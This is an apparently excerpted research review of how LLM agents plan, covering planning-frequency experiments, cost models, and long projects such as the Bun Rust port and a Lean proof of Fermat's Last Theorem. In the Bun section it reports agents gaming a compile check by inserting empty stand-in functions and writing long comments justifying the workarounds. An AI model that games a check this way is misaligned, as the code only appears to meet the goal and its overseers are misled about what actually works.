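| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
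| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, yet it scored barely higher than never planning. Intermediate frequencies also did best in the network, where the researchers counted how often an agent returned to the point it had been at two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most, and the one that never planned also did it often. An agent may double back because it is wandering without a plan or because it keeps changing its plan.

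The agent that never planned couldn't write any reasoning, so its lower score could be due to the lack of reasoning in general rather than the lack of a plan. But extra computation can't explain why planning every four steps beat planning at every step, because the agent that planned at every step wrote the most.

The best planning frequency depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B did worse in Crafter the more it planned. In the network, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with no plan, or with an initial plan and few if any later ones, than with frequent planning. It also did much worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the markers for a plan with those it normally uses for reasoning. Some of the harm from frequent planning may therefore come from the required format.

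### Training an agent to decide for itself

Models told to plan only when necessary often planned at every step or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to decide when to plan. It first learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games played by the 70B model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It then practiced the game through reinforcement learning. A second copy went through the same training, but with all the plans deleted from the example games.

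| Training | Never plans | Decides when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.298 | 0.387 |

With both kinds of training, the small model slightly outscored the best 70B agent while writing 85% fewer tokens. With reinforcement learning alone, it did worse when it had the option to plan. Planning apparently helped only after the model had been trained on examples of useful plans.

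The fully trained agent could also follow plans written by people. With these plans, it finished the game by collecting a diamond, which it never did alone, though this took about 20 attempts. This is good evidence that a written plan can guide the agent's actions, but here people did the planning.

In another experiment, the researchers penalized the agent for every token it spent on planning. It planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed. They suggest the agent had begun to plan internally. It may instead have learned routines that worked without a plan, such as gathering wood before building a table. Changing the game's recipes and telling the agent about the change would help distinguish these explanations.

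### A whole plan or one call at a time

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that answer questions by looking up data. For the question of whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, a full plan has four calls: look up Google's employees, find Instagram's parent company, look up its employees, and compare the numbers. The later calls contain placeholders for the earlier results. Software runs the whole list and returns to the model only if a call fails, in which case the model rewrites the remaining steps.

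The step-by-step agent writes one call, receives the result and then writes the next. Both agents had the same tools and examples. The researchers tested four models on five sets of questions, of which these four results give an idea of the range:

| Questions and model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5 mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
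| GrailQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| GraphQ, GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 54.0% | 20,535 | 32,665 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Neither method was consistently more accurate, but the full plan typically needed only a third to half as many input tokens, because a step-by-step agent has to reread the tool descriptions and the growing record before every call. Otani and colleagues report that the full plan also reduced the amount of text both reasoning models wrote, but their detailed results show this only for GPT-5 mini.

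Gemini 3 Flash seems to have done poorly on GrailQA partly because it got stuck. It repeated an identical call on 29.3% of the questions when it worked step by step, compared with 1.9% when it wrote full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to plan all the way to the answer encourages a model to change its approach after a failure.

This kind of task favors planning ahead. The question largely determines which calls the agent needs, and the data stay the same while it works. A failed call does no damage, and an empty result is a clear signal to replan. (A wrong but plausible result wouldn't trigger a new plan, so the method depends on failures being visible.)

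Otani and colleagues accept that working step by step may be better when an agent has to explore. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) supports this, reporting that web agents completed more subgoals when they made a new plan after exploring.

The equal accuracy also doesn't show that the step-by-step agents were improvising. They saw the whole question at each step, so they could have worked out all four calls and written down only the next one.

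### Rewriting the plan after every action

Planning at every step brought almost no benefit in Crafter but helped a great deal in customer service. In *Pre-Act*, Rawat, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had agents write out all their remaining steps before each action and revise them after each result. They compared this with the *ReAct* loop, in which the agent's thoughts usually concern only the next action. Across five kinds of simulated customer conversation, GPT-4 Turbo completed the task 64% of the time with Pre-Act and 32% with ReAct. The gain ranged from 6 percentage points for delivery problems to 57 for gift cards.

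The instructions also made the agent summarize what it had already done, which could help it avoid mistakes without any foresight. The study did not include a version of the agent that wrote just as much text without a plan. Rawat and colleagues tested only one planning frequency, and revising the plan every few steps might have worked just as well.

### Feedback after every move

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocksworld problems, with three minutes for each. In one version, the model wrote a complete plan and, if the plan was invalid, started again without being told why it had failed. In the other, it made one move at a time in a simulator, received the new arrangement of blocks after each move, and could return to the start at any point.

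The model solved 65 problems with complete plans and 68 with feedback. Each problem was run only once, so a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The version with feedback used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem. It also gave up on six problems that it judged unsolvable, but the version with complete plans solved four of them.

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback the agent received. The simulator's feedback showed that a move was legal but not whether it brought the goal closer. A failed test helps a coding agent more because it can point to the fault.

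A second reason is that Blocksworld has no randomness and the model had a complete description of it, so in principle it could work out every result itself. Suchman's critique suggests that an agent that relies on reacting should do much worse here without feedback, but this model didn't. That is some evidence against pure improvisation, though Göbel and colleagues suspect the model was recalling familiar solutions rather than working out new ones.

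Acting step by step can even lower an agent's success rate when it can't recover from mistakes. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026), a run ended as soon as an agent tried an impossible action. GPT-4o solved 57.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan directly, 77.5% when it reasoned first, and at most 40% when it acted as an agent choosing one action at a time.

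An agent could always have written the whole plan first and then carried it out, so the environment doesn't explain the lower score. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, even though checking was safe. The researchers think the agents committed to actions before they had a complete plan. But the researchers deliberately left out reasoning models, which may be more likely to work out a plan before the first action.

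### When a new plan is worth its cost

Paglieri and colleagues describe the choice as a comparison of costs and benefits. The benefit of a new plan is the improvement in expected future reward over continuing with the old one. The costs are the tokens, the delay and the instability that comes from changing course. They model the last of these as

instability = *k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*)

where *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and *k* sets the scale. Perfect plans would cause no instability however often the agent made them, while poor plans do more harm the more often they change. The researchers use this formula to explain their results but don't measure its terms.

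A simple calculation shows why an intermediate frequency can be best. Suppose each new plan costs *c* points, and at every step there is a small chance *q* that something happens to make the current plan wrong. Until it replans, the agent then loses one point per step. If it replans every *n* steps, its average loss per step is roughly

*c*/*n* + *q*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term falls as plans become less frequent, and the second rises. With *c* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.05, the loss is 0.40 for an agent that plans at every step, 0.175 for one that plans every four steps and 0.225 for one that plans every eight. If something spoils the plan at half of all steps, planning at every step is best, with a loss of 0.40 compared with 0.45 for planning every two steps.

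Frequent replanning also helped in a less predictable setting, where a robot pushes a block. The controller in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), which isn't a language model, succeeded on an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. The search method FLARE also replans at every step, but makes many extra calls to a model to do so.

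Replanning at fixed intervals is crude because unexpected events can happen at any time. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that replanned only when its partner behaved unexpectedly. It earned about as much reward as an agent that replanned every ten steps, but made far fewer new plans. This approach resembles the override in Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design, which lets an agent keep its plan until something important changes.

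Planning helps most when early choices restrict later ones and the agent can predict the consequences. In the corridor, a plan saves steps if the door is locked but only adds tokens if it is open.

### Smaller gains for stronger models

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) switched a planning tool on and off and kept the rest of the scaffold the same. With the tool on, an agent wrote a plan at the start, could update it, and had the current version in its input at every turn. Weaker models solved more tasks with the tool, mainly because they kept working long enough to try changing the code. Stronger models solved about as many tasks as they did without it, but at lower cost, because they did less unnecessary checking after changing the code.

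*Embo-Harness* (2026) reports a similar result for recent frontier models controlling robots. In one version, an extra call to the model divided the task into subtasks before the robot started. This took longer and didn't improve performance.

These results could mean that stronger models already plan without being told to, that the tasks needed little planning, or that the models ignored the plans. The lower cost in Fan and colleagues' study makes the last explanation less likely there, since the planning tool evidently affected when the agents stopped.

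### The plan or the extra text

An agent told to plan also writes more before acting, rereads the goal and has more text in its context afterwards. Any of these could improve its score. When Oota and colleagues let agents try several types of plan and counted the best result, much of the gain came from the extra attempts.

More computation doesn't always help. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested a method that searches through partial plans. It used about 22 times as many tokens as writing the plan directly, but GPT-4o's success rate fell from 57.5% to 42.5%.

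A control with equally long text can separate some of these effects. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave customer-service agents either a plan written for the task or the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policies. The plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4), while the shuffled words made little difference compared with no added text. The content of the plans therefore mattered, but the agents hadn't written them, and a plan written for the task can reveal part of the solution.

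How much a plan helps also depends on which model wrote it. In *DCAS* (2026), a coding agent using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 42.8% of its tasks without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller model could evidently use a better plan than it could write. But the stronger model's plan may have helped by identifying the right part of the program rather than by putting the steps in a better order.

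A plan's effect on an agent's choices may have little to do with its sequence of steps. *The Default Trap* (2026) reports that a single sentence stating a priority shifted agents' choices by 87 to 100 percentage points in simulated retail and airline tasks. A plan that contains such a sentence could have the same effect even with its steps in the wrong order.

A better experiment would vary both the text and the task. In one version of the corridor the door is locked, and in the other it is open. Before moving, the agent writes either a plan or an equally long description of its surroundings. If planning helps because the agent looks ahead, writing a plan should help more than writing a description when the door is locked, but not much more when it is open. If the benefit comes from writing more, the plan and the description should help equally. The experimenter could then swap the plans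 between the two versions. If an agent with the locked-door plan sets off for the key even though the door is open, it is following the plan without checking whether it makes sense.

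## What long software projects show

By late 2026, agents were finishing projects that would take people months or years. Such a project requires planning far ahead only if some mistakes stay hidden until much later, so finishing one doesn't by itself show that an agent did so.

Suppose a job has 1,448 separate pieces and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checks, the chance of getting them all right is 0.9¹⁴⁴⁸, or about 10⁻⁶⁶. Suppose instead that a perfect check follows every attempt and the agent can try each piece up to ten times. If the attempts are independent, the agent has a better than 99.9999% chance of finishing the whole job without planning beyond the current piece. Someone still has to divide the job into pieces and choose checks that catch the mistakes that matter.

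Two projects have unusually detailed public records. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to convert Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 1,448 Zig files with about 535,000 lines of code, and the conversion took 11 days in May 2026. In August, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September. They wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anthropic owns Bun, so both accounts come from the company that makes the model.

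| Source of direction | Bun port | Fermat proof |
|---|---|---|
| Human lead | Chose the approach, started the work in stages and corrected the process | Wrote the one-line goal and occasionally set priorities |
| Written plan or task list | A translation guide and a table of memory rules | A shared graph of statements to prove, and a plan with time estimates |
| Existing structure | The Zig code, file by file | A published proof and libraries of earlier Lean work |
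| Checks | The Rust compiler, over a million test assertions, reviewing agents | Lean, reviewing agents |
| Agents' own decisions | How to translate each file and untangle its dependencies | Which intermediate statements to prove, and by which route |

### Converting Bun one file at a time

Sumner made the two decisions that shaped the port: to convert the whole program at once, and to keep the Rust code as close as possible to the Zig. The second provided a ready-made task list, because each Zig file became one Rust file. The existing tests were in a third language, so they could check the result.

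He spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, which wrote them up as a guide. Rust code has to account for how long each piece of data must stay in memory, so agents then worked this out and recorded it in a table. They tried both documents on three files before starting on the rest.

Most of the work ran in about 50 loops that Claude wrote and edited at Sumner's request. In a typical loop, one agent did a small task, two others looked for faults and a fourth fixed them. Up to 64 agents worked at once. An agent translating a file needed little more than that file and the two documents.

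According to the Bun post, none of the code worked when the agents finished writing it. They then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and then the failing tests. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. An agent with an error message and the code that caused it can do useful work without any representation of the whole project.

Sometimes the agents satisfied the immediate check in a way that undermined the real goal. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, they put empty stand-ins in place of functions that had errors. Programmers do this too when they intend to come back later, but the agents also wrote suspiciously long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed such comments, and the problem stopped within hours.

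One postponed task was missed. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the port gave each block a temporary size of 64, compared with up to 2,048 in the original. A comment said this would do "until Phase B", but no failing test prompted anyone to change it, and the temporary size was still there after the merge. It cut the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached. This was one of 19 known regressions, most of which came instead from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

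The agents showed the clearest sign of planning across the whole program when Sumner wanted to split the Rust code into about 100 parts with no circular dependencies. Agents first decided where all the tangled code should go and wrote it down, and a second loop then moved it. The planning required agents to consider how a large number of later changes would fit together, although Sumner, not the agents, separated the planning from the execution.

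### A proof plan that a computer can check

The Fermat agents had much less supervision. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line goal. But the agents followed an existing argument, a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, and took the opening steps from a project at Imperial College London. Kevin Buzzard, who leads that project, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

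But a published proof leaves out many details that a computer needs. The finished version uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents had to decide what most of them should be.

The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. Its main mechanism, described in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), lets an agent prove a theorem by assuming several simpler statements, even if nobody has proved them yet. Lean checks that the theorem follows from them. Each unproved statement then becomes a task that any agent can take on or divide further, and once agents have proved them all, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

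Lean confirms in advance that completing every step of a plan will achieve the goal, a guarantee few plans have, but it doesn't confirm that every step is possible. An intermediate statement may be false, or true but extremely hard to prove, so choosing good ones takes foresight even though a computer checks each proof immediately. On another Prove2Me project, an agent based its plan on a statement that a second agent later disproved. The first agent had to add a missing condition before that part of the proof could go ahead.

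Anthropic's excerpts from the agents' reasoning include some apparent lookahead. On the fourth day, an agent checked a colleague's estimate that a lemma would take a few days. It worked out that the proof would need another major theorem, which was expected to take months, and looked for a shortcut. On the ninth day, an agent found an elegant new way to prove a lemma by counting the zeros of a function. It then realized that this proof needed a theory the project didn't yet have, so it returned to its original plan.

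In the second case, the agent considered a route, worked out what it would require and rejected it for that reason. This is lookahead if the written reasoning caused the choice. An experimenter could test this by restarting the agent from the same point with the missing theory available and checking whether it takes the route it had rejected. The excerpts can't show how common such episodes were, because Claude chose most of the excerpts and Anthropic was looking for notable moments.

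The agents were much worse at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had expected to take weeks took just over two hours. A plan can put the steps in a workable order and still be badly wrong about how long they will take, which matters when an agent has to choose between two routes.

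### The same theorem with a thousand agents

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported a second run without Prove2Me or a human director. One lead agent and 999 helpers proved the theorem in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in an ordinary database. Their only instruction about dividing the work was that the lead should assign it.

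But the agents started with 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first run, as well as the theorem. The milestones amount to a coarse plan for the whole proof, and the agents had to fill in the details. Software also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going, so the team's persistence had some outside support. A run without the milestones would better test whether agents can make the overall plan themselves.

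### How a plan outlasts a context

Neither project could have fit in a single context window. The Bun port used 5.9 billion input tokens, not counting text the model reread from a cache. Coding agents usually work around this limit by storing plans outside the model.

A to-do list is a tool the model calls with a set of tasks, each marked as waiting, in progress or done. The scaffold stores the list and puts the current version back into the model's input. After fixing a bug, for example, the agent may still see "update the documentation" on its list, even if the original request is now hundreds of pages back. The planning tool that Fan and colleagues switched on and off worked similarly.

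In a planning mode, the scaffold lets the agent read files but not change them. The agent explores the code and proposes a plan, which the user can approve or correct. The scaffold then allows changes, with the approved plan in the context. This prevents the agent from changing files before it has a plan, but some of the foresight may come from the user.

A progress file helps an agent continue its work after the context fills up or the session ends. The agent writes down what it has finished, what it has decided and what comes next, and a new session starts by reading the file. The new session can recover the earlier reasoning only from this file and the state of the project, so anything missing from both is lost unless the agent can work it out again.

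Teams of agents need a shared plan. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a lead agent that hands out tasks to other agents working in parallel. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports a comparison by Cursor, which makes a code editor, of older and newer teams of agents building a database program. Better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

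Users can also store the goal without a plan. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi passes on advice to give the model success criteria to check its results against. An agent can then keep working towards the criteria while improvising every step.

### Is a plan in a file the agent's own?

One argument for counting a plan saved in a file as the agent's own is that an agent's memory is always outside the model. Even within a session, the scaffold stores the transcript and feeds it back at every step. If a plan the agent wrote in the transcript ten steps ago counts as its own, it seems arbitrary to exclude the same text because it was in a file. The file can also persist and guide the agent, as Bratman expects an intention to do.

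However, an agent starting a new session reads its own progress file as it would read a stranger's instructions. It may follow either without working out why the steps are in that order, like the systems Agre and Chapman criticized for running plans from a library.

These arguments are about different questions. A file counts here as the agent's plan if it represents later actions and influences what the agent does now. It is evidence of the agent's foresight only if the agent wrote or revised it by working out consequences. The shared plan in the first Fermat run meets both conditions, because the agents wrote it and changed it as they learned more. Bun's translation guide meets the first, but Sumner supplied much of the thinking behind it. The 59 milestones in the second Fermat run are good evidence that agents can follow a plan, but not that they can make one.

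When agents work as a team, the team may have a plan that the individual agents don't. An agent that takes one lemma from the graph may work on it without knowing anything about the rest of the proof.

### Time horizons and simulated businesses

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task an agent can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people need. In simplified form,

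P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *b* sets how steeply success falls and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

This horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how many steps ahead the agent looks. Some tasks take people a long time because there is a lot to read and type, not because early choices have distant consequences. Sumner estimates that the Bun port would have taken three engineers about a year, yet most of it consisted of small pieces that agents could check and redo. By contrast, the human player in Zhang and colleagues' study finished Bolt Unscrew Hard in under an hour, and no agent completed it in the same time. The port would take people thousands of times longer than the puzzle, but success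 at the puzzle depends far more on foresight.

Simulated businesses lack the constant checks that tests provide in software projects, since no test fails when the agent sets a bad price or accepts the wrong booking. But profit depends on pricing, memory and judgment as well as foresight. In Huang, Hong and colleagues' simulated camping-equipment shop, a simple rule-based program earned more than several models, so a high profit doesn't show that an agent looked ahead. An agent may also earn little only because it forgot a promise.

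Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a Minecraft experiment with even fewer checks, in which 50 agents using GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to "build a thriving civilization". Within 90 seconds, they had cut down almost all the trees within reach of their starting point. One agent became the leader and wrote a plan for the settlement, and the group set up rules, permits and a ration ledger, but they still spent the run in crowded shelters, short of food. Clearing the trees looks shortsighted, though collecting wood is the standard way to start the game. Each agent may have made a reasonable choice for a lone player without considering that 49 others were about to do the same.
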